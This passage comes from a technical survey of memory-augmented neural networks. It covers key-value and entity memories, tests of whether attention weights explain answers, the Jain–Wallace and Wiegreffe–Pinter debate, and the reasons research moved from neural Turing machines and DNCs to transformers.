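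The memory wasn't a complete store of the model's knowledge either. The model without a memory answered 54.4 percent of the questions correctly, so the embeddings alone can hold many of the answers. No question appears in both the training and test sets, but a training question may cover the same fact in reverse. The key-value network also scored 92 percent with each of the three sources on questions about how many votes a film had received on IMDb, which it answered with a category such as "famous" or "unknown". Wikipedia articles seldom give this information, so the network had probably learned the most common category. An attention weight on a window of the article would be a poor explanation of such an answer.

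In an example from Watanabe and colleagues, the article on the film *Koi... Mil Gaya* calls it a Bollywood film but doesn't name its language. To answer "Hindi", a model has to combine the article in its memory with something its weights learned in training. On a larger version of WikiMovies, where the articles lack some of the answers, a model that could pick only entities from the retrieved articles scored 45.1 percent, while one that could pick any entity in the dataset scored 57.5 percent.

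### Using the keys to find a fault

Readable keys let people check what the network looked up at each hop. Xu, Lai and colleagues (2019) did this in *Enhancing Key-Value Memory Neural Networks for Knowledge Based Question Answering*, using questions from WebQuestions and facts from Freebase. To answer "who does maggie grace play in taken", a network needs one key about Maggie Grace's characters and another about the characters in *Taken*. Xu and colleagues recorded the key with the highest weight at each hop for 50 questions with more than one condition. With the usual query update, the network picked the same key in the first two hops for 48 of the 50 questions.

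The usual update adds the value that the network has just read, but nothing about the key that led to it. Xu and colleagues therefore included the key:

q(j+1) = M(j)·[q(j), key read at hop j, value read at hop j]

The brackets join the three vectors end to end, and M(j) is a learned matrix. With this update, the network selected different keys in the first two hops, and its F1 on the test questions rose from 45.8 to 54.6 percent. These results support the diagnosis, much as Csordás and Schmidhuber's changes to the DNC supported theirs.

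They also added a STOP slot, which the network selects when it has read enough. At test time, a program collects the top key from each hop before STOP and runs these keys as a database query. The query's result is the answer, so the recorded keys determine it. When asked which team David Beckham played for in 2011, the network selected the key for Beckham's teams and then STOP. The record shows that the network ignored the year. About 80 percent of the errors on the development questions came from wrong keys, which such a record would reveal.

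### Recurrent entity networks

Miller and colleagues' network never changes its slots while it answers. The recurrent entity network of Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, has a small, fixed number of slots and updates their values with every sentence it reads. The keys stay the same after training. For a sentence with vector s, the network updates slot j, with key w(j) and value h(j), as follows:

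g(j) = σ(s·h(j) + s·w(j))

c(j) = φ(U·h(j) + V·w(j) + W·s)

h_new(j) = h(j) + g(j)·c(j)

The gate g(j) opens if the sentence matches the slot's key or its current value. The vector c(j) is the new content. U, V and W are learned matrices, and φ is a simple function. The network then rescales the value to length one, so old information fades as new information comes in.

Suppose a story begins "Mary picked up the ball" and continues "Mary went to the garden". Henaff and colleagues intended the first sentence to open the gates of the slots for Mary and the ball, because it matches both keys. The second sentence doesn't mention the ball, but the ball's slot now contains information about Mary, so the sentence can match that slot's value and update the ball's location too.

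The keys can be learned in training, or each can be tied to the embedding of a particular word. Henaff and colleagues used tied keys to inspect the memory's contents. They gave the network a twelve-sentence story about four people, two objects and four rooms, with a memory slot for each. Then they passed each slot's value through part of the output layer and listed the closest words in the vocabulary. For all six people and objects, the closest word was the correct final location. For example, the closest word for the milk's slot was "garden", where Mary had put the milk down.

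The slots for the rooms contained nothing useful. For example, the closest word for the bedroom's slot was "hallway". Henaff and colleagues think this happened because the task included no questions such as "who is in the kitchen?" Tying a key to a word therefore determines which word the slot is associated with, but what the slot stores about that word still depends on training. Henaff and colleagues also showed the slots for only one story and didn't test whether changing a slot would change the answer accordingly.

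The network that produced this display had tied keys, but the best-scoring entity network did not. With a separate network trained for each task on 10,000 questions, the untied version was the first model to pass all twenty bAbI tasks, with an average error of 0.5 percent. In a comparison using a simpler sentence encoder, tying the keys raised the average error from 10.9 to 13.7 percent, mostly because the error on the induction task rose from zero to 46.5 percent.

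Tied keys worked well on the Children's Book Test, where each of the ten slots had one of the candidate answers as its key. A simplified version answered 61.6 percent of the questions about names correctly, compared with 48.4 percent for the general version. The simplified version leaves out the rescaling and uses the encoded text itself as the new content, so each slot's value is its starting vector plus the sum of the encoded text windows, weighted by the gates. One could list each window's exact contribution, which isn't possible in the general version.

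The contents of the slots can also depend on the question. In *Question Dependent Recurrent Entity Network for Question Answering*, Madotto and Attardi (2017) added the match between the sentence and the question to every slot's gate. This raised accuracy from 40.1 to 62.8 percent on CNN news articles split into windows. The slots therefore show what the network kept for one question, and another question about the same article could leave different contents.

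Later work showed that a slot named after an entity may contain little information about it. In *What do Entity-Centric Models Learn?*, Aina, Silberer and colleagues (2019) tied the keys of an entity network to characters in the TV series *Friends* and trained it to identify whom words such as "you" and "she" refer to. With every character counted equally, its F1 was 52.5 percent, compared with 34.4 percent for an LSTM without the memory. However, the network failed a test of whether it had encoded facts such as a character's gender. An important part of its advantage came from using the same vector for a character whether they were speaking or being mentioned. This let it learn that "I" refers to the speaker, which only requires the characters' vectors to differ, as they already did because they were initialized randomly.

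It is even harder to tell what a slot represents if designers don't tie the keys to anything. *Dynamic Key-Value Memory Networks for Knowledge Tracing* (2016) presents a memory for tracking what students know. Its keys are learned in training and then fixed, while its values change with every exercise. The paper reports that the model can discover the concepts behind the exercises, which human experts usually identify. In *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021), researchers compared how the memory changed after a question on one skill with how it changed after a question on both that skill and another. They tried several memory sizes but did not observe the relationship they were looking for.

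### Database entries in conversation

*Key-Value Retrieval Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Eric, Krishnan and colleagues, 2017) describes an in-car assistant that uses a key-value memory. The assistant answers questions about the driver's calendar, the weather and nearby places. The database for each conversation contains at most 230 triples, such as (dinner, time, 8pm). Each triple's key is the sum of the embeddings of its subject and relation, as in Miller and colleagues' network.

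The value is a placeholder. If a meeting is at 5pm, the network outputs a symbol meaning "meeting time", and a program replaces the symbol with the database entry, "5pm". Designers therefore fixed the meaning of both key and value. If the entry is changed to 6pm, the assistant will tell the driver 6pm whenever the network outputs that symbol, without any retraining.

Different entries can have the same key. One calendar in the dataset lists three optometrist appointments, with the driver's sister, Jeff and Alex. The times of all three have the same key because the subject and relation are the same, so the attention scores can't show which appointment the output refers to.

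At each word of the reply, the network gives every key a score and adds it to the score of the matching placeholder. Ordinary words get their scores from the conversation. The F1 for mentioning the right entities was 48.0 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for the same network without access to the database and 60.7 percent for people. People who rated replies to sample conversations found a system of hand-written rules slightly more correct than the network (3.96 out of 5, against 3.70). Eric and colleagues published these results and sample conversations but not the attention scores behind the replies, so readers can check an answer against the database but can't see which entries the network used.

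### Memory for rare events

In *Learning to Remember Rare Events* (2017), Kaiser, Roy and colleagues built a memory for cases that a network sees only once or twice, such as the German spelling of "Dostoevsky" in a translation system. Each key is the vector that a chosen layer of the network computes for an example, and its value is the correct answer for that example, such as an image's class or the next word of a translation. People can read the values, whose meaning comes from the training data, but not the keys, whose meaning depends on what the layer has learned.

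The memory makes a hard read and returns the value with the closest key. During training, it then compares this value with the correct answer. If the value is wrong, it stores the new example in one of the slots that have gone longest without an update. If the value is right, it updates the existing key by averaging it with the new one:

k_new = (q + k) / ‖q + k‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the new key always has a length of one.

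Kaiser and colleagues suggest that people could trace the memory back to training examples, which might help explain the network's decisions. They didn't test this, and averaging makes it difficult. If the stored key and the new query are nearly the same, each update roughly halves the earlier examples' share of the key. After five such updates, the example that created the slot accounts for about 3 percent of the key. Tracing a decision would require a separate log of every example that had changed the slot.

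They did show that the contents of the memory affect the output. They stored examples from half of the test sentences in the memory of a trained translation system. On the other half, the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 23.16 to 23.60. When they stored the whole test set, including the correct translations, the score on the full set rose from 23.29 to 31.11. The weights stayed fixed, so the memory must have caused the improvement. The experiment doesn't show which slots were responsible for a particular word, because the system combines the memory's output with that of an LSTM. In their image classifier, however, the prediction is the value with the closest key, so a single slot determines the answer. Given one drawing of each of 20 unfamiliar characters, the classifier recognized new drawings of them 95.0 percent of the time.

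## Tests of whether memory reads explained the answers (2017 to 2020)

Few of the researchers who published attention tables and traces checked whether the answers depended on the slots shown. From 2017 onward, several groups ran experiments relevant to this question. Some changed the attention weights or removed words from the input and measured the effect on the output, which tests whether reads are faithful. Others withheld the text that was supposed to fill the memory, or measured how much of the output came from elsewhere in the network, which tests whether the memory is a complete store. A few of the results measure only accuracy.

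### Flat attention weights on clinical text

Šuster, Sushil and Daelemans chose memory networks for medical question answering because they considered the design transparent and easy to extend (*Why can't memory networks read effectively?*, 2019). They used CliCR, a set of about 100,000 questions based on clinical case reports. Each question is a sentence with a missing medical problem, test or treatment, and the candidate answers are all the entities in the report, 112 on average. Each memory slot held a five-word window around a candidate, as in the work on children's books.

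The network fitted its training data well but reached an F1 of only 16.8 out of 100 on the test questions. Always picking the entity that the report mentions most often scored 19.0. BiDAF, a network that combines an LSTM with attention but never compresses the passage into a single vector, scored 52.8.

Part of the problem was the output layer, which had separate weights for each of about 567,000 possible answers. Around 60 percent of the answers to the development questions never occurred as answers in training, so the network couldn't learn suitable weights for them. On test questions whose answers were also answers in training, F1 rose to 25.0.

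The other part was the soft read. Šuster and colleagues trained a version with numbered symbols in place of entthe entities' names, and found that the largest attention weight averaged only 0.016. If 300 slots are full and the top slot has this weight, the others have 0.0033 each when they share the rest equally. If another question then moves the top weight to a different slot, the average changes by only 1.3 percent of the difference between the two slots' values. The output layer therefore receives nearly the same vector for every question about a passage, roughly the mean of all its windows. A rule that picks the top slot avoids this because it depends only on which weight is largest.

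The flat weights partly reflect the scoring formula. Without a key strength like the neural Turing machine's, a softmax over cosine similarities can't give any of 300 slots more than 2.4 percent of the weight. Šuster and colleagues tried several other scoring functions and kept this one because it was simple and worked well. The end-to-end memory network uses dot products, which have no such limit, and many of its published weights were close to one. Soft reads therefore risk producing flat weights, but not every memory network has them.

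| Version of the network | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 16.8 |
| Answer taken directly from the top slot | 34.7 |
| Numbered symbols for entities | 18.1 |
| Numbered symbols, and an extra input that marks the top slot's entity | 33.9 |

Taking the answer directly from the top slot fixes both problems at once, because it also removes the huge output layer. The last two rows better separate the effects of the two problems. Numbered symbols reduce the output layer to 443 possible answers, nearly all of which occur in training, but this adds only 1.3 points. Marking the top slot's entity adds another 15.8 points. With pretrained word embeddings, the marked version scored 36.7, and removing the averaged vector raised this to 38.7, so the soft read had become useless or slightly harmful.

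These accuracy results also bear on what a trace can explain. Reads are faithful by design when the network answers directly from the top slot, but naming that slot explains very little when it supplies 1.6 percent of a blended vector. Here, the change that made the read easier to trace also made the network more accurate, though it still trailed a baseline that simply compared pretrained embeddings of the question and the passage (43.7).

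### Answers without the passage

Memory networks had done much better on the Children's Book Test, where each question offers ten candidates. To find out how much the memory contributed, Kaushik and Lipton trained a key-value memory network on real questions with meaningless passages. Šuster and colleagues trained a classifier that received only the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by type of missing word.

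| Study | Input | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaushik and Lipton | Passage and question | 35.0 | 37.6 | 52.5 | 55.2 |
| Kaushik and Lipton | Question only | 29.1 | 32.4 | 55.7 | 56.9 |
| Šuster and colleagues | Passage and question | 44.5 | 48.2 | 67.5 | 63.2 |
| Šuster and colleagues | Question only | 43.1 | 45.3 | 67.2 | 63.5 |

Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. In both studies, including the passage raised accuracy by at most six percentage points, and it didn't raise accuracy on prepositions at all. Kaushik and Lipton also tested a version that stored whole sentences in its slots. When the missing word was a person or place, this version was right about as often with only the last of the twenty sentences (22.8 percent) as with all of them (22.6 percent). On common nouns, it did worse with only the last sentence (24.8 percent)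 than with all twenty (31.6 percent).

The passages do contain useful information. A different network, the gated attention reader, answered 74.9 percent of the questions about names with the passage and 50.6 percent without it. Šuster and colleagues conclude that the dataset is biased and that the memory network was also poor at relating the passage to the question.

The results show that the memory did not hold everything needed to answer the questions, since trained weights could supply most of the answers without it. They are weaker evidence about whether the reads were faithful, because the networks without passages were trained separately, and a network that has a passage may use it even if it could have guessed the answer. One could check this by emptying the memory of the network trained with passages, after training, and asking it the same questions.

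Replacing names with symbols makes answers harder to guess. On CNN news articles, which use such symbols, the gated attention reader's accuracy fell from 77.8 percent with the article to 25.6 percent without it.

Questions that need several facts pose a further problem, because an attention table with one column per hop looks like a chain of reasoning. *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) examined two datasets whose questions are supposed to require such chains, WikiHop and HotpotQA. In WikiHop, a question gives a subject and a relation, such as a person and "employer", and the model picks the answer from a list. Chen and Durrett also converted HotpotQA to multiple choice by adding nine random entities from the documents to each correct answer.

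| Model | WikiHop, multiple choice (%) | HotpotQA, multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and candidates only | 59.7 | 68.0 |
| Memory network | 61.8 | 68.8 |

The memory network barely beat a model that never saw the documents. In one WikiHop question about an employer, only one candidate is an organization that could employ anyone, so a model can answer it without reading the documents. When the models had to find the answer in the text of HotpotQA instead of choosing from a list, the memory network answered 18.8 percent of the questions exactly right, compared with 42.5 percent for an extended version of BiDAF.

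A model can also answer correctly from the text without taking several steps. Chen and Durrett trained a model that scored each sentence independently. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 66 percent of the WikiHop questions and 57 percent of the HotpotQA questions, where random choice gives about 6 percent. One question asks for the head office of a hotel company connected with the Oberoi family. The intended chain goes from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi, but the sentence about Delhi also contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find it in one step. A second hop in an attention table for such a question would not be evidence that the network needed two facts.

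Training the attention directly doesn't seem to have solved the problem. According to Šuster and colleagues, another paper by Chen and Durrett, submitted to a 2019 conference and then withdrawn, showed that memory networks still performed far worse than competing models on WikiHop and bAbI after strong supervision on where to attend. This result, which concerns accuracy, suggests that directing a memory network's attention to the right sentences is not enough if it can't combine them.

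### Routes around the memory

A controller with its own running state may bypass the memory, and Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, found that this happened in some DNCs. A DNC's output is a sum of two parts:

y(t) = W_h·h(t) + W_μ·μ(t) + b

Here h(t) is the controller's output, μ(t) is what the network has just read from memory, W_h and W_μ are learned weights, and b is an offset. Franke and colleagues measured the memory's influence by comparing the full output with the output from the memory part alone. They trained several networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Networks that relied heavily on the memory performed well. In networks that failed to learn the task properly, the memory had almost no influence on the answers. Those of them that fit their training questions did not generalize.

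They suspect that the direct route from controller to output gives a strong training signal from the start, while the memory at first returns only noise, so the controller learns to do without it. To counter this, they used dropout on the direct route:

y(t) = W_h·(h(t)∘r(t)) + W_μ·μ(t)

The symbol ∘ means element-by-element multiplication, and r(t) is a random list of zeros and ones, redrawn at each step. With a 10 percent dropout rate and a 256-unit controller, about 26 of the controller's outputs are missing from the direct route at any step. This makes the direct route less reliable, so using the memory becomes more worthwhile.

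On the bAbI tasks, this change alone reduced the average error over five training runs from 17.6 to 9.7 percent. These networks had a simplified memory without temporal links, which Franke and colleagues removed because the DNC hardly used them to answer questions. Keeping the controller's signals within a steady range as well reduced the error to 6.3 percent.

The traces also became easier to interpret. In the original DNC, the gates that control writing and freeing showed no clear pattern on a sample story. In the improved network, the write gate stayed closed for uninformative words such as articles, and the memory's influence was greatest when the network had to answer. A network that bypasses its memory still produces read weights for every slot, so its trace looks like any other, and anyone inspecting it needs a separate measure of the memory's influence.

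The measure that Franke and colleagues used can understate the memory's role. The controller also receives what the network read at the previous step, so information from the memory can reach the output through the controller's direct route. The dropout encourages the network to use the memory, but it doesn't make the memory a complete store, because it applies only during training and the direct route is fully open afterward.

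Language models with a memory of recent words had a similar weakness. Daniluk, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *Frustratingly Short Attention Spans in Neural Language Modeling*, let an LSTM attend to its own earlier outputs while predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles. Their best design splits each output into a key, a value and a part that predicts the next word. The model attended mainly to its five most recent outputs. The researchers varied the size of the memory to check whether older outputs mattered.

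| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| LSTM without the memory | 85.2 |
| Separate keys and values, memory of 1 output | 76.1 |
| Separate keys and values, memory of 5 outputs | 75.8 |
| Separate keys and values, memory of 15 outputs | 75.8 |
| No attention, last outputs joined together (4-gram version) | 75.9 |

A softmax over a single slot always gives it a weight of one, so attention over a memory of one output can't select anything. Yet the model with only one slot achieved almost all of the improvement over the plain LSTM. Choosing among slots therefore contributed very little, and a plot of attention over several slots would describe only a minor part of how the model works.

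Most of the model's information about earlier parts of an article must have come through the LSTM's running state. Daniluk and colleagues reset that state only between articles, so it could carry information from much further back than the memory could. The running state also makes the slots hard to label. A slot plotted under the word "Paris" holds the LSTM's output after that word, which may contain information about many earlier words.

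### Alternative weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace (2019) ran the best-known tests of whether attention explains a model's predictions, in *Attention is not Explanation*. They argue that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both on text classification, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and on question answering, including three bAbI tasks and CNN articles. Most of their networks used a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text forwards and backwards and produces a vector for each word. Attention then takes a weighted average of these vectors.

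For the first test, they measured a word's importance by its gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input) and by how far the output moved when they left the word out. They compared these rankings with the attention weights using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows the average τ between attention and gradients for the bidirectional LSTM and for a simpler network that encodes every word separately.

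| Dataset | Bidirectional LSTM | Words encoded separately |
|---|---|---|
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| bAbI, three supporting facts | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.65 |

A τ of 0.17 means that the two rankings agree on about 59 percent of word pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance, while a τ of 0.84 means they agree on 92 percent. Comparing attention with the effect of leaving out each word gave similarly low τ values for the LSTM, from 0.11 to 0.31 on the bAbI tasks. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that many irrelevant words could lower τ by adding noise. But the gradients and the leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, and noise should have affected that comparison too.

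For the second test, they kept a trained network's word vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering.

In a negative film review, the network gave much of its attention to "waste" and estimated a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. With alternative weights that emphasized "was", the prediction was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. Such cases were common in every dataset, even where the original attention was concentrated on one word. The main exception was diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes. When the network predicted diabetes, moving its attention did change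 the output, probably because a few words in the notes are decisive.

The LSTM probably explains these results. Because it processes the whole review, its vector for "was" can contain the information that the film was a waste of time. If every word's vector points equally strongly towards "negative", any set of weights that sum to one gives the same average. The weights then show which vectors the network drew on, but not which words the information came from.

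The end-to-end memory network encodes each sentence separately, so its slots resemble those of the simpler network, whose attention agreed much better with the other measures. The slots in a DNC come from a recurrent controller, and those in Daniluk and colleagues' language model come from an LSTM, so the low figures are more relevant to these two designs. Jain and Wallace did not test networks with several hops. Their bidirectional LSTM also answered only 48 percent of the two-fact questions correctly, and attention in a network that fails about half the time may differ from attention in one that has learned the task.

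### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept that attention agrees poorly with the other measures but dispute the argument from alternative weights. In a trained network, one component computes the weights and the others learn to work with them. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and searched for new weights separately for every text. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number, which makes its success unsurprising. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that one valid explanation doesn't exclude another.

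They proposed four tests and ran them on binary classification with the same kind of LSTM. They first gave every word equal weight. F1 fell by less than 0.01 on two news datasets, so the learned attention had hardly mattered and these datasets couldn't settle the dispute. Next, they trained eight networks from different random starts. The weights stayed similar from run to run for sentences from film reviews but varied widely for hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis, so finding very different alternative weights for those notes is less surprising.

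In the third test, they took the weights from the LSTM and used them in a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. The fourth test was to train a complete network to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. Its loss for each text was

loss = TVD(predictions) − λ·KL(attention weights)

TVD measures how much the two networks' predictions differ, KL measures how much their attention weights differ, and λ sets the balance between the two. The network had to learn one way of computing attention for all texts, which left it much less freedom than a separate search for each text would have. The table shows F1 scores.

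| Network | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM | Equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Word by word | Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | Learned by this network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word by word | From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
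| Word by word | From the imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler network performed better with the original LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. Weights from the imitating network made it much worse on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures something real about which words matter, and that the alternatives are not equally good explanations.

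The results from the imitating networks nevertheless confirmed part of the original claim. With suitable values of λ, these networks matched the original F1 scores, and their predictions differed from the original's by an average of only 0.014 to 0.036. Their attention differed by 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. Jain and Wallace found weights that differed more, but this is still a large difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that the result should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention weights.

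The two papers disagree more about what an explanation has to do than about the evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which gives a person a sensible account of a decision, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached it. Their test with the simpler network shows that the weights are informative about the task, but it can't show that the LSTM relied on the highlighted words. The imitating networks don't show that the original network's attention was unfaithful either, since two networks can reach the same prediction in different ways.

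The most relevant experiment for judging whether memory reads are faithful removed words from the input, and neither side disputes its results. Removing words is much closer to changing what a slot stores than rearranging attention weights is. In the LSTM networks, the words with the most attention were often not the ones whose removal changed the output most.

*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) repeated Jain and Wallace's tests on hospital records. Alternative attention weights left the predictions unchanged in most cases, and attention again agreed better with gradients in simple networks than in LSTMs. A later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), also holds that attention weights must agree with the model's behaviour to explain its reasoning. None of this work tested a memory whose contents people could edit.

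### A shortcut found in the attention weights

Attention weights can still suggest what to test. Burns, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Attention to Reveal Shortcomings in Memory Models*, trained an end-to-end memory network on stories about what people believe. In these stories, milk is moved, and Sally may or may not know about it. In the hardest type, Sally knows, but Anne doesn't know that Sally knows. The correct answer to each question is either the milk's first or second location.

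| Question | Sally's belief is true | Sally's belief is false | Anne is wrong about Sally's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | Second | First | Second |
| Where does Sally think that Anne searches for the milk? | Second | First | First |

The network learned to answer the question about Anne, which seems harder, but not the one about Sally. Burns and colleagues averaged its attention over all stories of each type. For the question about Anne, the pattern varied with the type of story, and the network attended to sentences such as "Sally exited the kitchen". For the question about Sally, the pattern was the same for every type.

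They inferred that the network was sorting stories by type instead of tracking beliefs. The word "exited" separates the stories in the first column from the others, which is enough to answer the question about Anne. The question about Sally requires distinguishing the second column from the third, and both contain that word.

To check this, Burns and colleagues changed the data so that the answer about Sally in the false-belief stories was the second location. The network then answered all the questions about Sally correctly. This fits their explanation, but it is a weak test, because the answer is now the second location in every type of story, so the network no longer needs to tell them apart. A stronger test would take a false-belief story, delete the sentence about Sally leaving, and ask the question about Anne again. If the network relies on that sentence to identify the type of story,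 its answer should change from the first location to the second.

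## Why research moved from external memory to transformers (2016 to 2020)

Researchers probably gave up external memory because soft reads and writes took a lot of computing resources, training was unreliable, computation ran step by step, and results on real text were weak. These problems apply mainly to the neural Turing machine (NTM) and the DNC, which write to their memory at every step. Memory networks mostly just read, and much of their design survives in the transformer. Doubts about attention tables and traces can't explain the change, because most of the tests came too late. The transformer appeared in June 2017, two years before Jain and Wallace's paper.

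### The cost of touching every slot

A soft read averages over the whole memory, so a million slots require a million comparisons at every step. Training takes even more resources, because backpropagation uses the memory's contents from each step, and a simple program therefore keeps a full copy per step. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both the computation and the storage, and proposed a design that needs less of each, sparse access memory (SAM).

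In SAM, each read gives nonzero weight only to the few slots that best match the query, typically four or eight. A search index finds these slots without checking every one, so search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of slots. The network writes to the slots it has just read or to the slot it has left unused for longest, which it first resets to zero. Since each step changes so few slots, the training program records only the changes instead of copying the whole memory, then undoes them in reverse order during backpropagation.

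| Measurement | NTM | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one forward and backward pass, 1 million slots | 12 seconds | 7 milliseconds |
| Computer memory to train over 100 steps, 64,000 slots | 29 GiB | 7.8 MiB |

SAM also needs 53 MiB to set up its 64,000 slots. It was about 1,600 times faster than the NTM with the index, and still over 100 times faster when it compared the query with every slot, so most of the time saved comes from sparse reads and writes.

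The DNC needs more computation and computer memory because its table of temporal links has an entry for every pair of slots. The table has 4.2 million entries for 2,048 slots and a trillion for a million slots. Graves and colleagues had proposed an approximation that grows more slowly. Rae and colleagues reduced the table further by keeping at most eight links per slot in each direction. At 2,048 slots, their sparse DNC was about 440 times faster than the ordinary one and used about 240 times less computer memory. They couldn't compare larger sizes because the ordinary DNC didn't fit on the machine.

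The sparse networks learned at least as well as the dense ones. SAM matched the NTM on copying and learned sorting and associative recall faster. After training on recall sequences of up to 10,000 steps, it could handle sequences of 200,000. Sparse access should also make a memory easier to inspect. With four heads that each read four slots, a complete log lists at most sixteen slots per step, and resetting a slot before reusing it removes the residue that a soft overwrite leaves behind. (Writes to slots that the network has just read still add new content to old.)

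Heavy computation was probably not the main obstacle to external memory, since SAM reduced it eight months before the transformer appeared and did not bring external memory back. Rae and colleagues argued that no memory searched by content could scale better than SAM, but admitted they could only guess which kind of memory would become standard. The transformer became standard even though it scales much worse than SAM. It compares every position in a text with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the comparisons.

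### Networks that failed to train

Training problems emerged within a year of the first NTM paper. Zhang, Yu and Zhou (2015), in *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines*, reported that the network "does not always converge", meaning its error doesn't always settle at a low value. Training was harder with a large memory, and the network rarely converged on associative recall. They saw similar instability on synthetic questions about stories. Adding a second, linked memory helped. Their best version learned associative recall in about 37,000 training iterations, compared with 50,000 for the NTM when it converged. These are typical runs chosen from at least five per model, so the comparison is rough.

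Graves and colleagues had not released their code, so other researchers had to write their own. Collier and Beel found seven public versions in 2018. In three of them, training sometimes failed because the gradients stopped being valid numbers. Collier and Beel suspected that the memory's initial contents, which the original paper doesn't specify, mattered a lot. They compared three ways of setting them, with ten training runs for each. The table shows how long each took to learn a task relative to the fastest.

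| Initial contents of the memory | Copying | Repeated copying | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tiny number everywhere | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Values learned in training | 3.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 |
| Random numbers | Not learned in the time allowed | 1.35 | 5.3 |

The original NTM paper didn't specify the memory's starting values, and this omission made a workable design seem unreliable. Five of the seven public versions started with random numbers. They may have had trouble because random numbers can match a search by content as if they were stored data, whereas identical slots all get the same weight. Collier and Beel didn't test this explanation. When they started the memory with a tiny constant instead, their NTM learned about as fast as the original, and it learned to copy four to five times faster than an LSTM.

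The repairs that Csordás and Schmidhuber made to the DNC in 2019 also made its results more consistent. Their own version of the original DNC averaged 16.9 percent error on the bAbI tasks, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points between runs. Masked searches and proper erasure reduced the error to 9.5 percent and the standard deviation to 1.6 points, with almost no increase in running time. Results on the path-finding task still varied widely, with an average error of 40.7 percent and a standard deviation of 34.9 points. The error on the induction task stayed at about 54 percent.

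By the time these repairs came out, the transformer was already available. Anyone choosing a design in 2016 or 2017 would have seen an NTM that often failed for no known reason, which probably discouraged many people from using it.

### Writing one step at a time

Graphics processors are fast because they do thousands of similar calculations at once. A recurrent network can't make full use of them because it has to finish computing each running state before starting the next. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the network's training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the input.

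An NTM also has to process a sequence one step at a time, because what it reads from memory at step 100 depends on what it wrote at step 99, which depends on what it had read before. A feedforward controller doesn't remove this dependence, because the memory still carries information from step to step. Training can process many examples in parallel, but computer memory limits how many fit when sequences are long. A dense NTM uses up that space even faster because it keeps copies of its external memory during training.

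The transformer avoids this kind of waiting within a layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) compared the transformer's attention layers with recurrent layers for a text of n positions, each represented by a vector of d numbers. The entries show how each quantity grows.

| | Attention layer | Recurrent layer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | n²·d | n·d² |
| Steps that have to happen in order | Constant | n |
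| Longest path between two positions | Constant | n |

For a sentence of 50 words and vectors of 512 numbers, these formulas give 1.3 million calculations for attention and 13.1 million for recurrence. For a text of 10,000 words, attention needs about twenty times as many as recurrence, but it can still do them all at once. The short path also helps, because training signals fade less when they pass through fewer steps.

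The advantage showed in English-to-German translation. The smaller transformer scored 27.3 BLEU after twelve hours of training on eight graphics processors. The best earlier result, from several models combined, was 26.4. A leading recurrent system had scored 24.6 as a single model, using about seven times as much computation for training as the smaller transformer. A larger transformer reached 28.4 after three and a half days of training.

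Step-by-step computation explains the decline of the NTM and the DNC well, but it doesn't explain the decline of the end-to-end memory network. That network can encode all its sentences at once, and only its three or so hops must run in sequence. Vaswani and colleagues cite it as a network that uses repeated attention instead of stepping through the text.

### Artificial tasks and real text

Researchers working on external memory knew that it was still unproven outside the laboratory. In 2016, Rae and colleagues wrote of such networks' "limited success in real world application". Two years later, Collier and Beel still described memory networks as beating the LSTM on artificial tasks, while the LSTM had led in handwriting recognition, speech recognition and translation.

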